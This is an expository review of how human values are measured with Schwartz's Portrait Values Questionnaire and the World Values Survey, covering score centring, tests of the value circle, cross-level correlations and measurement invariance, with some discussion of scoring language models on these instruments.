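| Portraits per value | 3 to 6 | 2, or 3 for universalism | 3 for each of the 19 |
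| Time for most people | 4–8 minutes | 2–5 minutes | 4–8 minutes |

The second sentence in the older portraits can make them hard to answer. One PVQ-40 portrait for power begins "It is important to him to be rich" and adds that he wants a lot of money and expensive things. A respondent who wants savings but not expensive things has no clear answer. The PVQ-RR uses one sentence per portrait, which avoids this problem and makes its 57 items about as quick to answer as the older 40.

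How well the PVQ-21 separates the ten values depends on the statistical method. Schwartz and Cieciuch note that it distinguishes only seven in factor analysis, which checks whether each value's items share a common source of variation. Researchers therefore have to merge some neighbouring pairs. When Schwartz used *multidimensional scaling*, which maps correlations, all ten values were distinct in 79% of 71 PVQ-21 samples but only 44% of 97 PVQ-40 samples. This comparison favours the PVQ-21, because values separate more clearly in large samples. Every PVQ-21 sample had more than 1,000 respondents, while most PVQ-40 samples had between 150 and 300. Because the PVQ-21 has only two portraits for most values, it is safer to use its scores for the four groups than for the ten values.

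### Scoring and centring

A value's raw score is the average rating of its portraits. Centring then subtracts the respondent's average over all the portraits:

centred score = (average rating of the value's portraits) − (average rating of all portraits)

Suppose a short questionnaire measures four values with three portraits each. Ana rates the benevolence portraits 6, 6 and 5. Ben rates every portrait one point lower than Ana does, so his benevolence ratings are 5, 5 and 4.

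| | Ana, raw | Ben, raw | Ana, centred | Ben, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.67 | 4.67 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Self-direction | 5.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tradition | 4.33 | 3.33 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Power | 3.00 | 2.00 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Average of all portraits | 4.50 | 3.50 | 0 | 0 |

Ana and Ben have the same centred profile. If Ben is only more reluctant to call anyone similar to himself, centring has corrected for a difference in how they use the scale. But the labels they chose suggest that they may really differ, since Ana finds people who want power "a little like me" and Ben finds them "not like me". If Ben cares less about everything, the centred scores can't show it. In the extreme case, someone who answers "very much like me" to every portrait and someone who answers "not like me at all" to every portrait both score zero on every value.

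Centring also limits how far scores can spread. Because the scale stops at 6, someone whose ratings average 5.5 can't score above 0.5 on any value, while someone who averages 3.5 can reach 2.5. A respondent who rates nearly everything highly will therefore seem to have no strong favourites.

Schwartz defends centring on the grounds that people use rating scales differently and that trade-offs between values guide behaviour, so researchers should measure relative importance. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, question whether a person's average rating reflects only how they use the scale. They suggest that people with high averages may be more guided by values in general.

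They tested this with the 2012 ESS answers of 54,673 adults in 29 countries. A person's average rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and at 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. Centring the scores reduced the correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction from 0.23 to 0.11. It made little difference to correlations with more specific questions. For example, the correlation between tradition and being religious fell from 0.33 to 0.30.

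These results are inconclusive because feeling positive about oneself was an agree-or-disagree question, and a person who tends to agree with everything would score high on both that question and the average. But the average also correlated at 0.14 with people's ratings of their own health on a scale from very bad to very good, so a habit of agreeing is probably not the whole explanation. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre, but they argue against routinely discarding the average.

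Whether to centre the scores also depends on the analysis. Schwartz's manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not. In the 2012 study, Schwartz and his colleagues centred the ratings to calculate simple correlations and used raw ratings for everything else.

### How researchers test the circle

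Tests of the circle start with correlations across people. With ten values there are 45 pairs, and with nineteen there are 171, too many to judge by eye. Multidimensional scaling turns them into a map. It represents each value, or each portrait, as a point on a plane, and a computer moves the points until highly correlated ones are close together and weakly or negatively correlated ones are far apart. In the version that value researchers normally use, only the ranking of the correlations matters. The computer tries to minimise a quantity called *stress*:

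stress = √( Σ (*d*ᵢⱼ − *d̂*ᵢⱼ)² / Σ *d*ᵢⱼ² )

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between points *i* and *j* on the map, and *d̂*ᵢⱼ is the nearest distance that would put all the pairs in the right order. Stress is zero if the ranking of the distances matches the ranking of the correlations.

This procedure does not force the points into a circle. They could fall along a line or into two clumps. But researchers draw the boundaries around each value's portraits by hand, and the boundaries may bend. Researchers also choose where the points start. In 2012, Schwartz and his colleagues started them on the circle that the theory predicts. This might have biased the result toward the theory, but they got very similar maps from a starting position calculated from the data.

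Those maps came from 15 samples in 10 countries. In 80% of the samples, at least 17 of the 19 values had their own region. The order was mostly as predicted, except that benevolence and universalism were swapped in all 15 samples. The theory put universalism next to self-direction, because both involve openness to other ideas, and benevolence next to the conservation values. On the maps, benevolence was generally beside self-direction, and universalism was beside humility and conformity.

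By 2021 the predicted order had changed to match. Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed PVQ-RR answers from 49 cultural groups and found all nineteen values in the predicted order. Since they had collected these answers between 2017 and 2020, this was a fair test of the revised order, but it does not support the original one. Schwartz had derived the original circle by reasoning about shared motivations, and he misplaced two of the ten values, both of which people tend to rate among the most important.

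Schwartz and Cieciuch also made a map for each group and rotated it to match the pooled map as closely as possible. Rotation is legitimate because only the distances between points are meaningful, and rotating a map doesn't change them. They measured the match with a coefficient that equals 1 when two patterns have the same shape, and counted 0.90 or higher as a good match. All 49 groups met this threshold on the first dimension and 40 met it on the second. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85 on the second dimension, which counts as a clear mismatch.

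Opposite values on the map are the ones whose raw scores have the weakest positive correlations. In the ESS data that Borg and Bardi used, 98% of the correlations between the ten raw scores were positive, with an average of 0.27 and a minimum of −0.04. Europeans who identify with people who want power are therefore hardly less likely than others to identify with people who want justice for everyone. Clearly negative correlations appear mostly after centring, partly for arithmetical reasons. If each value counts equally towards the average, a person's ten centred scores add up to zero. If all ten also vary equally between people, the average correlation between them has to be −1/9, or about −0.11, whatever people believe.

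Borg and Bardi found the circle with raw scores as well as centred ones, so it doesn't depend on centring. But centring makes it rounder. When they forced the ten points in the ESS data onto a perfect circle, stress was 0.101 with raw scores and 0.045 with centred ones.

The circle is also a pattern in correlations across respondents. One completed questionnaire gives a value profile but no correlations, so the answers from one person or one run of a language model cannot confirm or contradict the pattern. Testing whether a model's answers form the circle requires many sets of answers that differ from one another.

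Schwartz has also used behaviour to test the theory's prediction about outside variables. In one experiment, 90 students in Israel who had completed the older value survey each divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. The cooperative choice was to give up a small gain so that the other person received as much as possible. Making this choice correlated at 0.38 with benevolence and −0.37 with power, and the correlations for the other values fell steadily from benevolence to power in both directions around the 1992 circle. Of the students who were above the median on benevolence and below it on power, 87% cooperated, compared with between 35% and 43% in the other three groups. The groups were small, but this is what we would expect if people weigh the two values against each other.

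The pattern was less regular among 1,244 French respondents to the ESS who reported political acts such as demonstrating or boycotting a product. Activism correlated most positively with universalism (0.28) and most negatively with security (−0.31), as Schwartz predicted. Stimulation was out of order, with a higher correlation (0.21) than self-direction (0.17). Schwartz explains this by saying that some people take part in politics for the excitement. He may well be right, but because he treats such deviations as clues to extra motives, one misplaced correlation will never count as evidence against the circle. The maps are a harder test of the circle, and they led him to change its order.

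### Who has answered it

The 49 groups behind the published PVQ-RR results include 53,472 people, but few of the samples are nationally representative. Researchers around the world recruited respondents for their own studies and gave Schwartz a copy of their data in return for permission to use the questionnaire. Sample sizes range from 226 in Romania to 6,867 in the United States. In 19 groups, the average age was under 25. The Georgian sample had 316 people, 71% of them women, with an average age of 19.

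Recruitment for the 2012 study was just as informal. Finnish teachers gave the questionnaire to pupils to take home to their parents, and researchers in Turkey approached students in cafeterias. Such samples are adequate for testing whether the values form a circle, and their variety makes the test harder to pass, but they are poor evidence of what Georgians or Turks in general care about.

For this reason, and because the answers did not meet the strictest condition for comparing averages across groups, Schwartz and Cieciuch declined to publish norms and instead reported the distribution of the 49 group averages. The median centred score was 0.79 for caring, the highest of the nineteen values, and 0.60 for freedom of action. It was −0.72 for tradition, −1.33 for control of resources and −1.40 for dominance over people. Even at the 75th percentile, the group average for dominance was −1.11.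 A language model that ranks care for others highest and power lowest therefore has a profile that is ordinary for humans.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60 and found that it measured the nineteen values and the four groups consistently.

The PVQ-21 has the best samples, which come from the European Social Survey (ESS). According to the ESS's *The Human Values Scale* (2023), human values have been a core topic in every round since the survey began in 2002. National teams draw probability samples of residents aged 15 and over, so ESS averages describe whole populations, unlike PVQ-RR averages. *The Structural Organization of Human Values* (Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz, 2010) applied multidimensional scaling to 71 of these national samples from 32 countries, and the results supported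 the circular structure of values both across countries and over time within them.

Researchers who want human data to compare with a model therefore have to choose between detail and representativeness. The PVQ-RR measures nineteen values with three portraits each, but its data come mostly from convenience samples. The ESS has representative samples, but it uses the shortest version of the PVQ and covers only Europe and a few neighbouring countries such as Israel. ESS researchers recently revised the scale to 20 shorter and simpler items, so a model's answers to the new wording will not be directly comparable with the two decades of human answers to the old wording.

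## How far the two taxonomies overlap in human data

If the World Values Survey and Schwartz's questionnaire gave interchangeable results, researchers could work out a person's Schwartz profile from their World Values Survey answers. Checking this requires people who have answered both questionnaires, or countries with scores on both. Most early comparisons used countries, which Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz (2012), in *Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research*, attribute to the two scales not appearing in the same surveys. Datler, Jagodzinski and Schmidt (2013), in *Two theories on the test bench*, still found it unclear how different theories of values relate to each other, and described their own comparison as a first step.

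Inglehart and Welzel wrote in 2005 that value orientations set standards for desirable and undesirable goals, which is close to Schwartz's wording. The two approaches differ much more in how researchers turn their definitions into scores.

| | World Values Survey and cultural map | Portrait Values Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit described** | Societies | Individuals |
| **Definition of a value** | A standard for desirable and undesirable goals | A desirable goal that applies across situations and guides a person's life |
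| **Source of the dimensions** | Factor analysis of survey answers, which modernisation theory then explains | A theory of human needs, which researchers then test against correlations |
| **Item type** | Direct questions about priorities, moral judgements, feelings and acts | Ratings of one's similarity to a described person |
| **Trade-offs** | Respondents must choose among national aims and children's qualities, but not elsewhere | Respondents can rate everything highly, and centring recovers their priorities |
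| **Score** | Two coordinates | Ten or nineteen centred scores |
| **Samples** | National samples, drawn by probability methods in Wave 7 | Mostly convenience samples for the PVQ-RR, probability samples for the PVQ-21 |
| **Coverage over time** | Seven waves since 1981, worldwide | Every round of the European Social Survey since 2002, mostly in Europe |

### Countries: one shared dimension

Schwartz has a separate theory for societies, which he set out in *A Theory of Cultural Value Orientations* (2006). It starts from three problems that every society has to solve, and each problem gives one dimension:

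- **The individual and the group.** *Embeddedness* treats people as parts of a collective. *Autonomy* encourages them to pursue their own ideas (intellectual autonomy) and their own pleasures (affective autonomy).
- **Responsible behaviour.** *Hierarchy* relies on assigned roles. *Egalitarianism* asks people to see one another as moral equals.
- **The natural and social world.** *Mastery* favours changing it, and *harmony* favours fitting into it.

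There are seven orientations if the two kinds of autonomy are counted separately, and Schwartz found support for them in data from 73 countries. Measuring them doesn't require a new questionnaire because, according to Dülmer, Schwartz and colleagues, the 21 portraits in the European Social Survey can measure both individual and cultural values.

Autonomy sounds a lot like self-expression, and across countries the two do go together. Dobewall (2013), in *Human values and subjective well-being*, looked for the rotation of Inglehart's axes that would bring them closest to Schwartz's. This is a fair thing to try, since the direction of the axes on the cultural map was partly a choice to begin with. Across 47 countries, the best match came from a turn of 27 degrees, which amounts to replacing self-expression with the weighted sum

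0.89 × self-expression + 0.45 × secular-rational

This sum correlated at 0.82 with the dimension from embeddedness to autonomy. If the two original axes are uncorrelated and equally spread across those countries, self-expression alone would correlate with autonomy at about 0.73, so the rotation improved an already good match. Picking the best angle after seeing the data inflates the correlation slightly, but choosing a single angle can't account for much of a correlation this high.

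Schwartz's other main contrast, between hierarchy and mastery at one end and egalitarianism and harmony at the other, was nearly uncorrelated with the axis from traditional to secular-rational values, before and after rotation. The two theories therefore overlap at the country level, but only on one dimension of each.

Dobewall and Rudnev (2014), in *Common and Unique Features of Schwartz's and Inglehart's Value Theories*, reached a similar conclusion by using multidimensional scaling to place both sets of values on a single map. The line from embeddedness to autonomy tended to follow the diagonal of the cultural map, from traditional and survival values in the lower left to secular-rational and self-expression values in the upper right. Fog found that societies differ most along this same diagonal, which he interpreted as roughly their level of development. The two sets of values may overlap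 at the country level largely because both reflect how rich, educated and secure a society is.

### Individuals: much weaker links

Dobewall also ran the comparison on 46,444 individuals. For individuals, the relevant Schwartz dimension runs from conservation to openness to change. It correlated positively with both of Inglehart's axes, but the correlation peaked at only 0.24, when the axes were rotated 45 degrees. The shared variance is therefore 6% for individuals, compared with 67% for countries. If both scores follow bell curves, the more autonomous of two randomly chosen countries will also be further along Inglehart's rotated axis about 81% of the time. For two randomly chosen people, the one more open to change will be further along about 58% of the time.

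Waves 5 and 6 of the World Values Survey included a short Schwartz scale, which was dropped in Wave 7. Respondents heard ten portraits, one for each of the values in Schwartz's 1992 theory, and said how much they resembled the person in each. More than 170,000 people in 80 countries answered these items between 2005 and 2014, alongside the survey's usual questions about God, trust and national aims.

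Wave 5 of the World Values Survey used only one portrait for each Schwartz value, which is very little evidence for measuring a value. When Welzel analysed the answers in 2010, tradition and hedonism did not fit clearly into a two-dimensional structure, so he left them out. He grouped universalism with benevolence as altruism, and self-direction with stimulation as individualism. Beckers and colleagues report that people with stronger self-expression values scored higher on both altruism and individualism, but only in countries where the average level of self-expression was high.

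This makes it hard to convert one score into the other with a single formula. A possible explanation comes from *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, a meta-analysis of how Schwartz's four groups of values correlate in different countries. In most countries, the main opposition is between values that focus on other people and values that focus on oneself. An opposition between growth (openness and self-transcendence) and self-protection (conservation and self-enhancement) is pronounced only in more economically developed countries. Self-expression values seem to measure growth in this sense. Where growth values aren't positively correlated with each other, there is little reason to expect self-expression to predict all of them.

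Beckers and colleagues avoided the weakness of the ten-portrait scale by using the PVQ-40. In 2010 they gave it to 762 members of a German online panel, along with the twelve-aim version of Inglehart's postmaterialist index and a forerunner of Welzel's index of emancipative values. They replaced Welzel's questions about gender equality because they did not expect answers to statements such as "men make better political leaders" to vary much in developed countries.

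As one would expect, postmaterialism and self-expression both correlated positively with universalism and self-direction, and negatively with security and a merged score for tradition and conformity. Hedonism and stimulation correlated more strongly with self-expression than with postmaterialism, and benevolence correlated with neither. Whether benevolence is related to postmaterialism is unsettled, because an earlier study by Wilson, which used the older Schwartz Value Survey, found a positive correlation between them.

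None of these correlations exceeded 0.4. The panel overrepresented younger people, women and students, and a narrow sample tends to lower correlations. But even at a correlation of 0.4, one score accounts for only 16% of the variance in the other.

Beckers and colleagues then checked how well each measure predicted people's attitudes. The table shows the share of variance explained, starting from a model that includes only control variables such as age, education, religiosity and political orientation.

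| Attitude | Controls only | With postmaterialism | With self-expression | With PVQ | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to foreigners | 31% | 35% | 35% | 58% | 60% |
| Choice at the end of life | 22% | 22% | 29% | 25% | 30% |
| Sexual permissiveness | 20% | 20% | 35% | 35% | 42% |
| Unfaithfulness | 8% | 9% | 10% | 16% | 17% |

Self-expression and the PVQ each explained about 15 percentage points more of the variation in sexual permissiveness than the controls alone, and together they explained 22 points more. Two measures of the same thing would explain little more together than either does alone, so each captures something that the other misses.

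The PVQ was the best predictor overall, but the comparison favoured it because it contributed three scores to each model (conservation, openness and self-transcendence), while the other measures contributed one each. Self-expression had an advantage in predicting sexual permissiveness because the scale includes judgements about homosexuality, abortion and divorce, so it was partly predicting attitudes from other attitudes. Postmaterialism added almost nothing once the PVQ was in the model.

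Each taxonomy leaves out some of what the other covers. Beckers and colleagues concluded that neither postmaterialism nor self-expression represents Schwartz's self-enhancement values. Dobewall and Rudnev found that, at the individual level, the Schwartz items in their analysis do not capture Inglehart's survival values. This makes sense because the survival end of the axis includes unhappiness and distrust, which are not goals.

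### How countries can agree when people don't

A correlation of 0.82 between countries is compatible with one of 0.24 between people. Suppose three countries have four residents each, and each resident has a self-expression score and an openness score, both from 0 to 10.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1, 1 | 1, 7 | 7, 1 | 7, 7 | 4, 4 |
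| Country B | 2, 2 | 2, 8 | 8, 2 | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| Country C | 3, 3 | 3, 9 | 9, 3 | 9, 9 | 6, 6 |

The country averages correlate perfectly, but the correlation is zero within each country and 0.07 across all twelve people. The country-level and individual-level correlations can even have opposite signs. Removing persons 1 and 4 from every country leaves the averages unchanged, but the correlation across the remaining six people is −0.86.

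In real data, a factor such as national wealth or schooling could produce a step like the one from A to C by raising both averages a little. Differences between neighbours come from age, temperament, family and much else, which can affect one score without affecting the other. These individual differences are large, but they mostly cancel out in a national average.

Measurement error cancels out too, which makes the contrast look starker than it is. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

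*r* observed = *r* true × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

If the two reliabilities were as low as 0.4 and 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.24 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.49. Even then, about three quarters of the variance would be unshared.

Dobewall and Rudnev nonetheless describe the structures at the two levels as remarkably similar, because they found a Tucker's phi above 0.90. This coefficient equals 1 when two patterns have the same shape. It ignores overall size, so the same values can be neighbours on both maps even if the correlations between them are much stronger on one. For example, correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.7 between countries and of 0.24, 0.18 and −0.21 between people would give a phi of exactly 1, although the first set is more than three times as strong.

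### Converting answers from one instrument into scores on the other

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, turn answers to 242 WVS questions into Schwartz profiles, for people and language models alike. Their human data come from Wave 7, which has no portraits, so they needed another way to connect the questions to the values. They had five language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1) label every question with the Schwartz values it involves, and kept the labels that a majority chose. They then put each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A respondent's score on a value is the average over the questions with that label:

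score on value *k* = (sum of the answers to questions labelled *k*) / (number of questions labelled *k*)

One of the questions is how important friends are in the respondent's life. All five models labelled it with stimulation and conformity. An answer of "very important" therefore counts as 1.00 towards both values, and "rather important" counts as 0.66.

This choice is strange because Schwartz's benevolence value covers the welfare of people one is close to. A person might enjoy friends for the excitement, or keep them by not upsetting anyone, but neither is the obvious reading. Zhang and colleagues take the unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, but models trained on much of the same text can easily share a mistake, and four of the five labellers are also among the models under test.

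Stimulation and conformity are also on opposite sides of the value circle. In the German data, stimulation correlated at −0.22 with the merged score for tradition and conformity. A question that counts towards both stimulation and conformity makes their correlation more positive. If each value has ten questions, four of them shared, and answers to different questions are unrelated and vary equally, the two scores will correlate at 0.4 purely because of the shared questions. If enough questions are labelled with two opposing values, the conflicts that define Schwartz's theory could disappear from the scores, whatever the respondents believe.

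The resulting human profiles suggest that the problem goes beyond one question. On this scoring, the average human respondent's three highest values are universalism, power and conformity. People who answer Schwartz's own portraits rank power near the bottom, as in the 49 groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed. Those were mostly convenience samples, but better sampling seems unlikely to move power up to second place. More likely, a value's average depends on which questions are assigned to it. If most people everywhere say yes to those questions, the value will look important to everyone.

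The scoring described in the paper has no centring step either. About 24% of the human respondents score low on all ten values, and Zhang and colleagues treat them as a type of person, the "Quiet Conformist". Centred scores can't produce such a type, since nobody can be below their own average on everything. These respondents may care less about all ten values, or they may avoid the top of the scale.

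The mapping preserves some of the difference between sets of answers. If a model's survey answers are very unlike those of any human population, its ten scores will probably be unusual too, whatever the scores are called. Distances between people and models can therefore still be informative. But this doesn't support the names of the values or any conclusion that depends on them, such as the finding that most leading models resemble a human type high in stimulation and power.

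Researchers could build a better conversion from Waves 5 and 6, where the same people answered both the portraits and many of the same survey questions. They could use the human answers to estimate how well each question predicts each portrait, rather than asking models which values a question involves, and then test the result on people left out of the estimation. This conversion might do better than the correlations of 0.24 and 0.4 suggest, because those are for summary scores, and dozens of separate questions contain more information. Tradition would be a good candidate, because it correlates at about 0.3 with a single question about religiosity in the European Social Survey. Survival values are less promising, because Dobewall and Rudnev found no counterpart for them among the portraits.

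Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), whose *GYROval* test places models on Inglehart and Welzel's two axes, take the opposite position to Zhang and colleagues. They call the frameworks "mutually non-translatable" and say, for example, that a position on self-direction does not map directly onto the continuum from sacred to secular.

Correlations in human data give a more exact measure of the overlap. The typical error in predicting one standardised score from another is √(1 − *r*²), where 1 is the error from guessing the average. For a country's position between embeddedness and autonomy, a correlation of 0.82 reduces the error to 0.57, which is low enough for a rough translation. For a person's position between conservation and openness, a correlation of 0.24 reduces it only to 0.97. Didenko and colleagues therefore overstate the case for countries, at least on one dimension, but they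 are close to right about individuals. The weaker correlation is more relevant to Zhang and colleagues' method, because they score every respondent separately.

Both correlations describe how values vary among people, and they could be stronger, weaker or absent among language models. Testing this would require giving both questionnaires to many models and correlating the scores across them.

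## Whether scores can be compared across cultures

The distance between two countries on the cultural map is a difference between averages. Reading it as a difference in values assumes that the questions work the same way in both countries, so that people with the same values tend to give the same answers. Researchers call this condition measurement invariance and have tested it for both instruments. Their results differ a lot, partly because they ran different tests.

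### One question in two countries

Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested Welzel's index on World Values Survey data. One of its four parts is choice, which covers divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Sokolov assumed, as is usual in these tests, that each answer depends on a position that researchers can't observe directly:

*y* = τ + λη + ε

Here *y* is the answer and η is the respondent's position on choice. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when η rises by one. The intercept τ is the expected answer when η = 0, and ε covers everything else that affects the answer. To give η a scale, Sokolov set λ to 1 and τ to 0 for the divorce question in every country.

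Sokolov's supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* lists his estimates for the homosexuality question in Wave 6 (2010–14). The last two columns use the formula to give answers, relative to the average across countries, for people with the same position on choice.

| | Loading λ | Intercept τ | Expected answer at η = 1 | Expected answer at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.378 | −0.478 | −0.10 | 0.28 |
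| Pakistan | 1.125 | 0.294 | 1.42 | 2.54 |

A Jordanian and a Pakistani who agree about choice in general would give answers about 1.5 points apart at η = 1 and 2.3 points apart at η = 2.

*Configural* invariance requires the same questions to have clear loadings on the same construct in every group. Jordan and Pakistan both meet this condition here, since both loadings are well above zero. Pakistan did not meet it in Wave 4 (1999–2004), when its loading was 0.013 and Algeria's was 0.704. In that wave, Pakistanis who were more accepting of divorce and abortion were hardly more accepting of homosexuality. With configural invariance alone, researchers can say that a construct exists in both countries, but they can't compare any numbers.

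*Metric* invariance also requires equal loadings, and the loadings for Jordan and Pakistan clearly differ. If it holds between two countries, one unit of the construct means the same in both, and researchers can compare how strongly the construct is related to age or voting, for example.

To compare averages, researchers need *scalar* invariance, which requires equal intercepts as well. Even if the two loadings were the same, the difference in intercepts would make Jordanians' answers 0.77 points lower than those of Pakistanis with identical values.

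To test each step, researchers force the loadings or intercepts to be equal across cultures and check how much worse the statistical model fits the data. They often measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. Under a common rule, they reject equality if the CFI drops by more than 0.01 and a second index worsens by more than a set amount.

Scalar invariance rarely holds across dozens of countries, so statisticians have developed looser versions. *Partial* invariance requires only some of a construct's questions, usually at least two, to have equal loadings and intercepts across countries. *Approximate* invariance lets every country's loadings and intercepts differ slightly from the average. The researcher limits these differences by choosing their variance. A variance of 0.01 means about 95% of the differences should be within 0.2 of zero, and a variance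 of 0.05 widens that range to 0.44.

Researchers have not settled how much tolerance is safe. According to Sokolov's *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* (2021), early simulations suggested that 0.05 would do little harm, but later ones suggest that ranking countries accurately may require 0.01 or less. The study also tried *alignment*, which looks for the country averages that leave as few large differences in loadings and intercepts as possible, on answers from 60 countries about whether free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women are essential to democracy. Depending on the question, between 37% and 55% of countries had clearly deviating intercepts, well above the usual limits of 20% to 29%. But when Sokolov simulated data with the same deviations, the averages from alignment correlated above 0.98 with the true ones. A failed invariance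 test therefore doesn't show that country averages are badly wrong, though they may be biased.

### Loadings that vanish or change sign

In *Value Orientations from the World Values Survey* (2016), José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested both axes of the cultural map and Welzel's newer indices. They concluded that scores are mostly not comparable across countries, except among a few rich Western ones. Their evidence was narrower than this conclusion. Sokolov points out that they compared only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them represented by one country each, and included only two of the emancipative index's four parts.

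Alemán and Woods also tried to model 98 countries at once, but the software found no solution. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, describes the same problem with self-expression values and attributes it to too much non-invariance. He may be right, but such models also fail for technical reasons when there are many groups.

Sokolov tested all ten zones and all twelve questions in the emancipative index. The table gives some of his Wave 6 loadings for four zones. The Islamic East covers largely Muslim countries from Morocco to Iran, the Indic East runs from Pakistan to the Philippines, and the New West includes the United States and Australia. The loadings are standardised, and researchers usually consider those below 0.30 too weak to count.

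| Link | Islamic East | Indic East | New West | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech → voice | 0.25 | Left out | 0.58 | −0.33 |
| More say in government → voice | 0.28 | Left out | −0.39 | 0.87 |
| Men make better leaders (disagree) → equality | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Homosexuality → choice | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Abortion → choice | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Equality → whole index | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
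| Choice → whole index | 0.34 | Not significant | 0.80 | 0.66 |

"Left out" means Sokolov had to drop the question to get a solution. In sub-Saharan Africa, people who gave priority to free speech scored lower on the voice factor, and support for gender equality was almost unrelated to the rest of the index. In the Indic East, the link between equality and the index was slightly negative in Wave 5, at −0.14. Sokolov concludes that the index does not meet even the configural condition.

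Welzel had found positive loadings for all four parts in every zone, but his analysis started from finished scores for those parts. Sokolov applied a harder test by also checking whether the questions within each part belong together.

The test was partly unfair to voice and autonomy, though. Respondents choose two of the four aims on a card, so choosing free speech leaves only one place for more say in government. If everyone chose at random, the correlation between any two aims would be −1/3. Sokolov acknowledges that ordinary factor analysis does not suit such questions. But Ippel, Gelissen and Moors (2014), whom he cites, used a method designed for ranked answers and still found that the four-aim postmaterialist scale was not invariant across ten western European countries. It was much more stable over time within each country. The equality part also failed the test, even though its questions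 don't force respondents to choose between them.

Only choice had strong loadings everywhere, but it still failed the strict tests. Its CFI across the ten zones fell from 1.000 to 0.911 when loadings were held equal, and to 0.557 when intercepts were held equal too. It passed Sokolov's test of approximate invariance, though at a variance of 0.01 the result depended on which question set the scale.

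Sokolov then compared individual countries with a variance of 0.05. Choice passed in Waves 1, 2, 3 and 5 and was borderline in Wave 6. In Wave 4 it passed only after he removed Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. His explanation is that Islamic law treats homosexual acts as a crime but permits divorce and abortion in some circumstances, so people in those countries judge homosexuality separately.

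Sokolov's results support his claim that choice is the only comparable part of the index, but he did not run the approximate test on the other parts because they had failed the configural one. Equality might do better with different questions, since two of its three items load strongly in almost every zone.

### Whether the index needs to pass

Welzel and Inglehart argue that the tests are the wrong ones for their indices, though they do not dispute that the loadings vary. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015), they reject the premise that an index is valid only if its parts converge, and deny that patterns among individuals take priority over patterns among countries. The published version (2016) proposes external linkage, meaning an index's relationships with other facts about societies, as the main criterion of validity.

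The first point in dispute is whether the index of emancipative values is reflective or formative. In a *reflective* measure, the construct causes the answers, as a fever raises the reading on any thermometer. If two thermometers disagree, at least one is faulty. In a *formative* measure, the components define the construct, as a basket of goods defines a price index. Rents and food prices may rise together in one country and independently in another, and the price index is valid in both. If the emancipative values index is formative, the weak link between gender equality and its other components in sub-Saharan Africa is a fact about the region rather than a defect in the index.

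This defence works for some measures. Sokolov himself accepted it in 2021 for an index of authoritarian ideas about democracy, such as the belief that the army should take over when the government is incompetent. The index's loadings varied in size and even sign between countries, and he instead judged the index by how it related to outside variables.

He does not accept the defence for emancipative values. He expects that if the survey dropped one of the four parts, researchers would still estimate a country's emancipative values from the other three, which makes sense only if the parts are interchangeable signs of one thing. Welzel's code already estimates scores this way for respondents who are missing one part.

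In *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct*, Brauer, Day and Graham add a third possibility, that a construct is only a label for things that happen to be correlated. They argue that reliability and predictive success can't settle which kind a construct is, because all three kinds can produce similar statistics, so the choice has to rest on theory. Even a formative index needs comparable components, just as a price index needs "a loaf of bread" to mean roughly the same loaf everywhere.

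Welzel and Inglehart's second argument is that their indices describe societies. Choice and voice correlate at only 0.22 among individuals but at 0.62 among countries, and they argue that the second figure is more trustworthy because individual errors cancel out in averages. But errors that everyone in a country shares don't cancel out. If people in two countries favour something equally, but those in one prefer the ends of a four-point scale and those in the other avoid them, the two averages could be close to 4 and 3.

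Sokolov simulated 100 countries to show that shared errors can also inflate correlations. Among individuals, the two simulated attitudes had a correlation of about 0.25. When he added small country-level errors that were correlated with each other, the correlation between country averages rose to 0.55, which is close to the real figure for choice and voice. But he had assigned people to countries at random, so the true averages barely differed, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, compared with 0.04 for the errors. Real countries differ far more on questions about religion and sexuality, so errors of that size would make little difference on those questions.

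His test on real data found a smaller effect. Across countries, average choice scores correlated at −0.50 with willingness to fight for one's country, and at −0.44 after he adjusted them for measurement error. The adjustment is possible only for choice, so nobody knows how large the bias is in the other parts. His other objection is more damaging to the societal defence. Testing Welzel and Inglehart's own theory requires a measure that works for individuals, because in that theory security changes what individuals want, and those individuals then press for democracy.

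The third argument is about prediction. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complains that scholars reject constructs for lacking internal coherence even when they correlate strongly with the things they are expected to correlate with. He and Inglehart report that their indices explain 60% to 80% of the differences among about 100 countries in development, cultural legacy and the performance of institutions.

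The full index correlates at 0.83 with a measure of effective democracy, which shows that it measures something but not that every part contributes. Choice alone correlates at 0.81. Sokolov found that choice and equality together explained 66% of the differences in democracy, compared with 69% for the full index. These results support using choice, and perhaps equality, but give little reason to include voice and autonomy.

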